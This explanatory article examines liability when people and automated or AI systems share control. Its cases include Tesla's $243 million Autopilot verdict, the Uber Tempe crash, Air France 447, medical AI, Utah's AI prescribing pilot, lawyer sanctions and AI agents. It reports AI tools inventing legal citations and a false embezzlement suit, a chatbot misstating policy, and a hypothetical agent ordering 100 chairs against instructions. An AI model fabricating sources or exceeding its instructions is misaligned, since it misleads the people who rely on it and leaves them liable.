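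These tests don't answer the other two allegations. If Autopilot had been unavailable on Card Sound Road, or had locked McGee out for a week after his earlier lapses, its ability to recognise a parked Chevrolet would not have mattered. But those allegations depend on a guess about whether McGee would have reached for his phone without Autopilot. Tesla pointed out that he had driven the road dozens of times and had always braked for the stop sign himself. As proof that he was in control, it also stressed that the car had detected his hands on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds. This evidence also helps the claimants, because it means that a driver could pass the hands-on-wheel check while looking at the floor.

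Before the trial, Tesla asked for summary judgment, a ruling that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. It argued that McGee was the sole proximate cause of the crash. He had admitted that nothing prevented him from stopping, and the experts agreed that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to avoid it.

Bloom refused. Under Florida law, a proximate cause does not have to be the only cause or even the main one. McGee had accepted responsibility for driving safely, but that did not make him solely responsible for the crash, particularly since he had also testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid it. That testimony, together with evidence that Autopilot's design had made him complacent, was enough for a jury to find that Tesla had contributed too. Bloom was deciding only what a jury could find, because at this stage a judge has to read the evidence in favour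 of the side resisting the motion.

She did dismiss a claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented what Autopilot could do. In Florida, only someone who relied on a false statement can bring that claim, and the two people standing beside the Chevrolet had not relied on anything Tesla said. Bystanders therefore had to base their case on the design and the warnings. Tesla's publicity could still be used as evidence of what ordinary consumers expected.

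### How a 33% share became $243 million

The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the claimants in a separate case, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Clyde & Co's *Latest Verdict Against Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Will Embolden Plaintiffs with Similar Claims* (2025) reports that the jury valued the claimants' losses at $129 million. Tesla owed a third of that, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate for losses.

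| | Angulo | Benavides Leon's family | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses found by the jury | $70.0 million | $59.0 million | $129.0 million |
| Tesla's 33% | $23.1 million | $19.5 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | | | $200.0 million |
| Tesla owes | | | $242.6 million |

McGee's 67% share came to about $86 million. The claimants cannot collect that from Tesla, and the amount they received from McGee is confidential. Few drivers have enough wealth or insurance to pay such a sum, so the claimants will probably never recover most of the losses the jury attributed to him.

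Comparative fault reduced the compensatory damages but not the punitive damages, because those were for Tesla's own conduct. Punitive damages make up 82% of what Tesla owes. By Tesla's account, Florida law requires clear and convincing evidence of a disregard for human life comparable to manslaughter before they can be awarded. The claimants argued that Tesla had known since a fatal crash in 2016 that drivers were misusing Autopilot, and had kept selling it without making feasible changes. After that crash, the NTSB sent its recommendations to Tesla and five other carmakers, and Tesla did not respond.

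Evidence about the car's data may also have influenced the jury. The claimants accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash, which their forensic expert then recovered. Tesla said this was an honest mistake, according to Michigan Public (2025). Bloom had found no bad faith and ruled during the trial that the episode could not support punitive damages. But by then the jurors had heard about it at length, and she let the claimants' lawyers argue in closing that it showed Tesla knew the car was defective. Tesla calls this the most serious error of the trial. One of the claimants' experts told the press afterwards that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up.

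### Tesla's appeal

In its August 2025 motion, Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. It again argued that McGee was the sole cause, and said that even if Tesla bore some fault, McGee's share should have been much closer to 100%. It relied on *Kroon v. Beech Aircraft* (1980), in which a federal appeals court applying Florida law held that an aeroplane's design was not the cause of a crash where the pilot had been careless in the pre-flight check. The comparison is imperfect because the claimants in *Benavides* had evidence that Autopilot's design encouraged the carelessness Tesla was blaming.

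Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026. She said that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama (No. 26-10858), and several organisations filed briefs supporting it in July 2026. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the jury punished Tesla for offering one safety feature without adding others that were rare in 2019, and predicts that manufacturers will respond by leaving such features out. Tesla had already argued that, of more than 70 models with comparable driver assistance in 2019, only the Cadillac CT6 restricted where drivers could use it and only four watched the driver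 with a camera.

Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to enter judgment for Tesla, order a new trial, or at least cut the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Washington Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for business interests, challenges only the punitive damages. In the group's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), its lawyer stresses that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. A party with the smaller share of fault can still have behaved recklessly, so that finding alone does not settle whether Tesla should pay punitive damages.

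The claimants argue that manufacturers must guard against foreseeable carelessness, and they have so far persuaded a jury and the trial judge. They argued in 2025 that McGee's reliance on Autopilot could relieve Tesla of liability only if it was "highly unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre", and their experts considered his negligence a predictable consequence of the design. Their lawyer described the outcome as shared responsibility, according to Newsio's *Tesla asks for $243 million verdict to be tossed* (2025). The Chamber's point about industry custom is relevant but not decisive, since the Cadillac shows that at least one manufacturer could already restrict its system to suitable roads.

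Two of Tesla's narrower arguments may be more dangerous to the verdict. The first is that nobody can tell which defect the jury found, and that under Eleventh Circuit precedent such a verdict must be overturned if even one of the theories behind it lacked sufficient evidence. The claimants' weakest theory, probably the one about braking, could therefore undo the whole judgment and force a second trial.

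The second is a 2025 decision by a Florida appeals court, *Tesla v. Banner*. Jeremy Banner died in 2019 when his Model 3, on Autopilot, drove under a lorry's trailer. Insurance Journal's *Judge Finds Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect* (2023) reports that a trial judge found "reasonable evidence" that Tesla's managers knew Autopilot was defective, and let the family seek punitive damages. The appeals court reversed that ruling, noting that Tesla's technology met industry standards and that Tesla had warned drivers against misuse. Federal courts apply state law in cases like *Benavides*, so Tesla says *Banner* rules out punitive damages in that case too.

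Even if the Eleventh Circuit allows punitive damages, it may reduce them. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensation, which is $387 million if the cap is based on the full $129 million. The award is well below that. Tesla argues that the cap is based only on its own share of the compensation, which would limit the punitive damages to about $128 million. It also argues that the US Constitution limits them in this case to the amount of its share.

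| If the appeals court | Tesla would owe about |
|---|---|
| upholds everything | $243 million |
| caps punitive damages at three times Tesla's share | $170 million |
| limits them to an amount equal to Tesla's share | $85 million |
| strikes them out | $43 million |
| also cuts the compensation as Tesla asks | $23 million |

Tesla refused the claimants' offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). If the court strikes out the punitive damages, that refusal will have saved Tesla money, not counting interest and legal costs. The appeal was still pending in July 2026, when the Washington Legal Foundation listed the case as in litigation.

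### The Uber crash in Tempe

In Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors held only the human overseer of a self-driving test car criminally responsible for a fatal crash. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. She was the first pedestrian known to have been killed by such a car. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking down. Investigators found that a television show was streaming on her phone.

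The NTSB found that Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing. The system classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, which it needed to predict her path. When it did detect the danger, it suppressed braking for a second, a delay Uber had designed to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving.

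Uber also managed its operators poorly. It had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and it rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras pointed at them. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and said an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

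Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for charging the company, but did not explain why in detail. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

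The case closely fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, except that Vasquez had some control. She could have watched the road, which was almost all her job required. But Uber developed the system, deployed it and employed her, and it had more opportunities than she did to prevent the death. Because of the plea and the settlement, no court compared her failure with the company's.

### The prosecution of Kevin Aziz Riad

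A driver of a privately owned car can face the same treatment. On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla Model S left a motorway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, with Autopilot on. It went through a red light at 74 miles an hour and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Los Angeles County prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. This was probably the first US felony case against a driver using a widely sold driver-assistance system.

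A Tesla engineer testified that sensors had detected Riad's hand on the wheel, but that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. The evidence that his hand was on the wheel would have helped Tesla in a civil trial, and Tesla tried to use similar data in *Benavides*. It did little for Riad in criminal court, because he was responsible for stopping at the light whether or not he was holding the wheel. He pleaded no contest in 2023 and received two years' probation. A judge later ordered him to pay $23,000 in restitution.

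Prosecutors did not charge Tesla, but the victims' families sued both Riad and the company. Riad's offence was much simpler to describe to a jury than a manslaughter case against Tesla would have been. Convicting the company on these facts would have been hard, because prosecutors would have needed to prove a culpable state of mind beyond reasonable doubt.

### The Autopilot trials that Tesla won

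Tesla won two civil trials in California in 2023, as Insurance Journal notes. In the first, Justine Hsu said that Autopilot had swerved her Model S into a kerb on a city street in 2019 and that the airbag had injured her. A Los Angeles jury awarded her nothing. Jurors told Reuters that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car did not drive itself, and they blamed the crash on distraction.

The second trial concerned a 2019 crash in which Micah Lee's Model 3 left a motorway east of Los Angeles at 65 miles an hour, hit a palm tree and caught fire. Lee died, and his two passengers, one of them an eight-year-old boy, were badly hurt. The passengers argued that Autopilot had turned the wheel. Tesla replied that Lee had been drinking and that nobody could show Autopilot was on. In October 2023 a Riverside County jury voted nine to three that the car had no manufacturing defect.

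The identity of the victims may partly explain *Benavides*. Marquette University Law School points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, whereas Benavides Leon had no part in the driving. A jury may well find it easier to compensate a bystander than a driver who ignored warnings. But Lee's passengers were also blameless, and they lost. They had to prove that something had gone wrong with one particular car, with little data to help them. The *Benavides* claimants had recovered the car's data and could attack the design of every car Tesla had sold with that version of Autopilot.

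### What settlements hide

Tesla has settled several Autopilot cases since the *Benavides* verdict. In September 2025 it settled with the family of Jovani Maldonado, a 15-year-old who died in 2019 when a Tesla on Autopilot hit the pickup his father was driving on a California motorway. In September 2026 it settled the Mendoza case. Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died in February 2023 when his Model S hit a fire engine parked to protect the scene of an earlier accident on a motorway in Walnut Creek, California. His family said he had believed Tesla's claims about what Autopilot could do.

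The verdict may have made Tesla more willing to settle, but the timing is weak evidence for this. Tesla settled with Walter Huang's family in 2024, more than a year before it lost in Miami, and companies often settle as a trial approaches.

A settlement leaves the division of fault undecided, and the amount paid is usually confidential. Even when the amount is known, outsiders can't tell why the company agreed to it. A company that pays $5 million for a $20 million loss may think it was 25% at fault, that it had a one-in-four chance of being held liable for everything, or that a trial would embarrass it. Evidence that would have come out at trial may also stay confidential, including data that could help the next claimant.

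Settlements also distort the public record. A company has an incentive to settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the ones it expects to win. If Tesla does this, its trial record will make its legal position look stronger than it is. The record could also make that position look weaker than it is, because claimants' lawyers choose which drivers and victims to put in front of a jury.

### Air France Flight 447

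Aviation has dealt with these questions for longer, but its best-known case was no easier to resolve. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed, so the aircraft's computers received inconsistent speeds and the autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended. Two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night, while the captain was resting.

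The aircraft was still flyable, and the speed readings were wrong for less than a minute. But the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings lost lift. The crew never recognised the stall, although a warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The BEA, France's air accident investigator, described both the crew's errors and the conditions that made them more likely. The pilots had not been trained to fly the aircraft manually at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The stall warning was also confusing. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computer treated it as invalid, and started again when the pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the correct response. A pilot could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing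 the problem.

The pilots had died, so only the companies, Airbus and Air France, stood trial in Paris in 2022 for involuntary manslaughter. Airbus had known that this model of probe seemed to freeze more often than others, and earlier flights had reported similar incidents. In April 2023 the court found that Airbus had been negligent in four ways, including failing to have the probes replaced and withholding information from airlines, and that Air France had been careless in how it informed its pilots about the problem. The court still acquitted both companies because it was not certain that acting properly would have prevented the crash. It held them liable under civil law, where it was enough that their faults had deprived the victims of a chance of survival.

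The Paris case and *Benavides* both depended on whether a better-designed or better-informed system would have changed what the human did. In *Benavides*, Judge Bloom let a civil jury decide this on the balance of probabilities, and the jury sided with the victims. The Paris court acquitted the companies because it required certainty to convict and some doubt remained.

Prosecutors appealed, although they had recommended acquittal at the first trial. The Paris appeal court reheard the case between September and November 2025. This time prosecutors asked the court to convict both companies, and it set its judgment for 21 May 2026. The maximum fine was €225,000 each, trivial for either company, so the victims' families were mainly seeking a formal finding of guilt.

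### Comparing the cases

| Crash | Victims | Who faced a claim or charge | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key Largo, 2019 | Two bystanders | Tesla and the driver (civil) | Tesla 33% at fault, under appeal; driver settled |
| Tempe, 2018 | A pedestrian | Safety driver (criminal); Uber settled with family | Guilty plea, three years' probation |
| Gardena, 2019 | Two people in another car | Driver (criminal); driver and Tesla (civil) | No-contest plea, two years' probation |
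| Hsu, 2019 | The driver | Tesla (civil) | Tesla won |
| Lee, 2019 | The driver and two passengers | Tesla (civil) | Tesla won |
| Air France 447, 2009 | 228 passengers and crew | Airbus and Air France (criminal) | Acquitted at first trial in 2023, then retried on appeal |

In the two American criminal cases, prosecutors charged a surviving overseer but not the company. The French prosecutors pursued companies, but they had no surviving pilot to charge, and French law makes it fairly easy to prosecute a company for manslaughter. The civil claims mostly targeted the developer, as one would expect if claimants look for a defendant who can pay.

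The available evidence differed just as much. Investigators in Tempe had video of the safety driver's face as well as Uber's logs. Searchers took almost two years to find Flight 447's recorders on the sea floor, and without them nobody could have known what the pilots did. Lee's passengers could not prove that Autopilot was on. A company that holds the only good record of a crash has a big advantage over everyone else, and the claimants in *Benavides* overcame it only by hiring an expert to recover the data.

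These six cases are too few and too varied to show a trend. They come from two countries and include both criminal and civil cases, and only three of the American ones reached a jury. The *Benavides* jury's 67–33 split applies to one driver with 23 recorded lapses and one version of Autopilot, and another jury could have divided the fault quite differently on the same evidence.

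## Who answers when an AI advises or acts and a person signs off?

A driver supervising a car may have only seconds to correct its mistake, but a professional who signs off on an AI's work can usually check it first. A doctor can look at a scan again, and a lawyer can look up a case before filing a brief. Nothing happens until they sign, so they can rarely claim that they had no time to react. They also owe a professional duty to a particular patient or client.

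The extra time helps only if the person signing off can tell whether the AI is right. A lawyer can find out in minutes whether a case the AI cites exists, but a doctor may have no practical way to check an AI's estimate that a patient has a 30% chance of a stroke.

### Doctors who follow or override an AI

American malpractice law applies the same way whether or not a doctor used AI, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). Courts have decided few cases about medical AI, so the table is based on the ordinary tests of professional care and causation.

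| | Doctor follows the AI | Doctor overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | No injury, so no claim | Liable if competent doctors would have done what the AI advised; otherwise probably protected |
| AI is wrong | Liable if competent doctors would not have done what the AI advised; otherwise probably protected | No injury from the AI's error, so no claim |

Suppose the standard dose of a drug is 10 milligrams, and an AI recommends 20 for a particular patient. If the doctor prescribes 20 and it harms the patient, she will probably be liable because she departed from standard care. Price, Gerke and Cohen reached this conclusion in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2019, as MedTech Dive reported. If she prescribes 10 and the patient gets worse because the AI was right, she is probably not liable, since she did what other doctors would have done.

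A cautious doctor can therefore protect herself by using AI only to confirm what she already planned to do. But an AI that outperforms doctors must sometimes disagree with them, and Price and colleagues warned that doctors may reject its advice when it does, "in some cases to patients' detriment" (quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*).

Reading a scan is harder to judge because there is no standard answer. If a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour, missing it is negligent even if the AI missed it too. If only the AI could see it, the test is whether a competent radiologist would have investigated the AI's mark before dismissing it. That depends partly on how often the AI raises false alarms. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who studies malpractice, told AJMC that error rates can strongly influence jurors. Mock jurors have judged radiologists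 more harshly for rejecting a correct AI finding.

The standard of care could eventually require doctors to consult an AI, a possibility Etkin and Joralemon (2026) describe in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*. Even then, a doctor would not be negligent every time she disagreed with a tool that outperforms the average doctor. The tool may be less accurate for patients like hers, or she may have information about the patient that the tool lacks.

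When the AI is wrong and any competent doctor would have believed it, the patient may have no malpractice claim against the doctor and would then have to seek compensation from the hospital or the developer. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* calls it a legal fiction to treat AI as purely advisory, because doctors are unlikely to catch most of its errors, especially if their hospital has told them it performs better than they do.

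### The learned-intermediary rule

If a patient sues the developer for failing to warn him, the learned-intermediary rule may block the claim. Manufacturers must normally warn the people who use their products, but a drug company can fulfil this duty by warning the prescribing doctor, as Rybicki and Sacks (2025) explain. Courts reason that the doctor knows the patient and can judge how a general warning applies to him. The rule also covers medical devices. It protects a manufacturer only if the warning to the doctor was adequate, and it does not protect against a claim that the product's design was defective.

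Etkin and Joralemon think the rule may still protect developers whose AI assists doctors, for example by flagging drug interactions in a hospital's records system. A developer that has told doctors the AI is unreliable for patients with kidney disease may not have to tell the patients as well.

The rule assumes that the doctor can use the warning. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on AI misdiagnosis, objects that when a language model produces fluent but invented evidence, the developer is better placed than a busy doctor to detect it. The objection is weaker for specific, known faults. A doctor who has read the warning about kidney disease can ignore the AI for those patients, but she can't act on a general warning that the AI "may make mistakes".

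Developers could lose this protection if their AI bypasses the doctor. *Shifting Liability*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives the example of an AI that picks out normal scans so that no doctor has to look at them. A chatbot that advises patients directly also bypasses the doctor. In one study, ChatGPT answered that the Covid drug Paxlovid does not interact with verapamil, a blood-pressure drug, although taking them together can cause dangerously low blood pressure. Etkin and Joralemon say that when no doctor is involved, the duty to warn is owed directly to the patient, but that courts have not settled which kind of liability applies.

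In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida held in May 2025 that a chatbot could count as a product for a design-defect claim. The case settled in January 2026, before an appeals court reviewed the decision.

Doctors may still bear some responsibility when patients get advice from a chatbot. In a survey of 2,406 American adults, 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of these users had changed their medication because of it. Etkin and Joralemon argue that failing to ask patients about such advice could come to count as malpractice. Doctors must already ask what their patients are taking, so a duty to ask about chatbot advice would mostly concern drugs that a patient has stopped or is thinking of starting.

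### Utah's prescribing pilot

A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 gradually removes the doctor from individual decisions. Patients with mild to moderate acne upload photographs and a medical history to an app from Nolla Health, and its AI can prescribe creams and other topical drugs. The app refers severe cases to a doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

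The stages below come from KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* and the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The last column applies ordinary negligence principles to each stage.

| Stage | What doctors check | How a doctor could be negligent |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two doctors approve every prescription before a pharmacy receives it | Approving a prescription that a competent doctor would refuse |
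| About 500 more patients | Doctors review prescriptions weekly, after the AI has issued them | Overlooking an error, or failing to contact the patient after finding one |
| Afterwards | Doctors check at least 10% each month, plus every reported adverse event or disagreement | Accepting a poor protocol, or ignoring a pattern of errors |

On paper, the assignment of responsibility never changes. Every prescription goes out under the licence of a human doctor, the "prescriber of record". Patients keep their right to sue for malpractice, and Nolla must either carry insurance for harm its AI causes or set aside its own funds to cover it. Nolla cannot use its terms of service to broadly disclaim liability.

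In practice, the doctor's responsibility changes a great deal. By the last stage, she may never see nine out of ten prescriptions that carry her name. A patient harmed by one of them can't claim that she misread his photographs. He would have to show that she supervised the system carelessly, or bring a claim against Nolla, which is now in effect the prescriber. If the law blamed the doctor just because her name was on the prescription, she would be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

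Sampling is also a weak safeguard for any one patient. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and one is dangerous. A random 10% sample has a 10% chance of including it, and by then the patient already has the drug. If the mistake recurred once a month, doctors would have only about an even chance of finding it within seven months. The first stage has a similar limit, because an AI that makes a dangerous error in one case in 100 has a 37% chance of getting through 100 patients without one. Utah reduces the danger mainly by restricting the AI to low-risk drugs. To move beyond the first stage, a system must also agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and never fail to stop when the rules require it.

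Utah had already begun a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. In its first five months, reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In 97% of cases, either the first or a second reviewer considered the renewal appropriate, so the doctors sometimes disagreed with each other. Utah originally required 250 reviewed prescriptions in total before Doctronic could move to the next stage, but now requires 250 in each group of drugs.

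Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, finds Doctronic's contract murky about the company's accountability for patients' injuries, TechTarget reports. A proposal by Abràmoff and colleagues, described in *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms*, would make this clearer. It would hold developers liable for autonomous AI that people use properly, and clinicians liable for AI whose output they can evaluate themselves. Under that rule, liability for Nolla's mistakes would move from the doctors to the company as the pilot progressed. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that a draft Utah law would count a review as meaningful only if a clinician evaluates the particular output before it reaches the patient. Only Nolla's first stage meets that definition.

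### Lawyers who file invented citations

Courts have been much stricter with lawyers, whose mistakes are easier to check. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first well-known American case, lawyers filed a brief written with ChatGPT that cited seven nonexistent cases. By February 2026, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed 239 American cases in which lawyers had filed AI-invented material, according to the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026).

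In *Fletcher*, the court found 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in a brief by Heather Hersh. She first said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. She admitted using AI only when the court asked her directly, and said it had only helped her organise her arguments. The court did not believe her and ordered her to pay $2,500. Chief Judge Elrod wrote that the penalty would probably have been lighter if she had been more forthcoming.

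Other penalties have varied widely. The Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $1,000 and referred her to the disciplinary authorities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026). The Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each, and the Ninth suspended two from practising before it for six months, according to Vaquill AI, a legal software company. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a case in which a lawyer and his firm had to pay more than $47,000 of their opponents' legal fees.

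Courts leave the duty with the lawyer mainly because it existed before AI and does not depend on how the brief was written. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit said a lawyer's duties of competence and honesty apply "no matter the tools attorneys use", as AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* recounts. According to the Daily Journal's *Another attorney sanctioned for failing to check AI-generated work* (2026), a California appeal court fined a lawyer $1,500 and called the duty to check citations nondelegable, meaning that a lawyer cannot pass it to anyone else.

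Elrod adds that lawyers can no longer plead ignorance of the risk. Her court considered making them certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text, but decided the existing rules were enough. She also notes that the errors are getting harder to spot, because AI now more often attributes false quotations to real cases. A lawyer can still catch these by reading the case, but that takes longer than confirming it exists.

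The opposing lawyer often has a chance to catch the error too. In September 2025, a California appeal court declined to award the opposing side its legal fees as a sanction, partly because that side had not noticed the fabricated citations either, according to the ABA Journal. In *Dec v. Mullin* (2026), the Seventh Circuit said that an opponent's failure to catch such errors gave it pause, "albeit to a lesser degree", but according to the National Law Review, it did not create a formal duty to check the other side's work. The person who signed the brief therefore remains responsible even when someone else could have caught the error later.

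None of these courts made an AI developer pay, and the rules they applied are for disciplining lawyers and parties. Holding the developer liable would require a separate claim. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for the developer after ChatGPT invented a lawsuit accusing a radio host of embezzlement. The journalist who received the false account had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and he soon established that the story was untrue. A lawyer suing over invented citations would face a similar difficulty, since she would have to explain why she ignored the warnings and didn't look up the cases.

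### Companies that use chatbots and screening tools

A company cannot avoid responsibility by treating its chatbot as a separate party. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The chatbot linked to another page of the website, which said the airline did not give the discount after travel.

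Air Canada refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website over another. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply to most companies that let a chatbot answer customers, since no employee has to approve what it tells them.

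*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether the developer can be liable as well. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and every employer rejected him. He alleges that its AI discriminates by race, age and disability. He says one rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

Workday argued that it only supplied software and that employers made the decisions. In July 2024, a federal court in San Francisco let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting applicants. The court contrasted Workday with a spreadsheet supplier, which would not be liable if an employer used its software to filter candidates. According to *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026), the theory covers what Workday's own AI does but not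 screening on criteria that an employer chose.

In June 2026, the judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Mobley has not yet proved any discrimination, and the court is due to consider in March 2027 whether the case can proceed as a full class action. If the agency theory survives, a developer whose AI ranks applicants could be liable even though an employer makes the final choice. The employer would also remain responsible for its own hiring.

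### Approving what an AI agent does

Agency law decides when one person's acts bind another. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense, because the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law requires an agent to be a person and treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. A user therefore can't blame the AI as a separate party that exceeded its instructions, although courts may still apply agency rules by analogy.

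Suppose an office manager asks an AI agent to buy ten chairs, and it proposes an order for 100. If she approves it, her employer is probably bound by the order, unless the seller knew or should have known that the order was a mistake. Whether she was careless depends mostly on the approval screen. She should have noticed the error if the screen clearly showed the quantity. If it showed only "place chair order", the design is more to blame, though the employer's ability to recover its purely economic loss may depend on its contract with the developer.

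She might instead approve all furniture orders under $5,000 in advance, much as a company gives a human buyer general authority. An order for 100 chairs at $40 each would then bind the company even though nobody had looked at it. An order for $20,000 would exceed her permission, but the seller could still enforce it if the company had led the seller to reasonably believe that the agent could place such orders. Lawyers call this apparent authority. If she was careless, her carelessness would now be in the permission she gave. For example, letting an agent read files without asking is easier to defend than letting it delete them.

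A user can be bound by a contract that an AI agent makes without asking for approval. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), trading programs agreed to sales at about 250 times the market price after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, and the exchange reversed them. The majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal held that the sales were valid contracts. To decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority considered what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. That approach works less well for an AI agent, whose developer may not know what it will be asked to buy.

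An injured outsider has a harder case when no one approved the action. The company isn't vicariously liable without a negligent employee, so the victim would have to show that the company was itself careless in letting the agent act alone, or that the agent's design was defective. *Garcia* may help with the second claim if other courts agree that such software is a product. The victim could propose an alternative design that asks for confirmation before any irreversible action. If the agent never asked for approval, the developer also can't argue that a human should have caught the mistake at that step.

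A user's permission may not be enough when an agent acts on somebody else's system. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, its browser agent, but did not sue the customers who used Comet to shop on Amazon. In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily barred Perplexity from using Comet in customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. The customers had allowed Comet to use their accounts, but the judge thought Amazon would probably show that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission too. An appeals court soon put the order on hold.

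## Whom do people blame when human and machine both err?

When a human and a machine both make a mistake and someone is hurt, people who read about it usually blame the human more. The difference ranges from large to almost nothing, depending on the experiment. But when only one of them makes a mistake, several experiments have found that people blame a machine more than a human who made the same mistake.

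Almost all the evidence comes from vignettes, short invented stories whose details researchers can change one at a time. For example, half the participants might read that a human was driving and the other half that a computer was. This is a good way to find out which details matter. But participants know nobody was really hurt, and they read only a few sentences, whereas a juror would hear days of evidence.

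### The five studies by Awad and colleagues

The best-known experiments are in Awad, Levine and colleagues' *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). In all the main stories, a car kills a pedestrian. A primary driver operates the car, and a secondary driver monitors the primary driver and should step in after an error. Either driver can be a human or a machine. An early version of the paper introduced the terms "missed intervention" and "bad intervention".

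In the bad-intervention story, the primary driver stays on a course that would hurt nobody, and the secondary driver steers into a pedestrian. In the missed-intervention story, the primary driver drives toward a pedestrian and the secondary driver does nothing, although swerving into the next lane would have saved everyone.

In Studies 1 to 3, participants rated on 100-point scales how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death. The researchers analysed the two ratings together, so the main results of these studies don't separate moral blame from causal responsibility. In Studies 4 and 5, the researchers asked only about blame.

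After a bad intervention, people blamed the driver who had made the mistake more than the one who hadn't. The difference in ratings was 64 points in Study 1 and 58 points in Study 2. Whether the driver at fault was a human or a machine changed the ratings by about 3 points at most, which the researchers did not consider reliable.

Missed interventions gave a different result. Both drivers had made a mistake, and participants consistently rated the human higher than the machine.

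| Study | Participants | Story | How much higher the human's rating was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 online workers | Plain description | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382 online workers | Plain description | 17.5 points |
| 3 | 389 online workers | Choice between killing one person and killing five | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 375 online workers | Imitation news article | 10.7 points |
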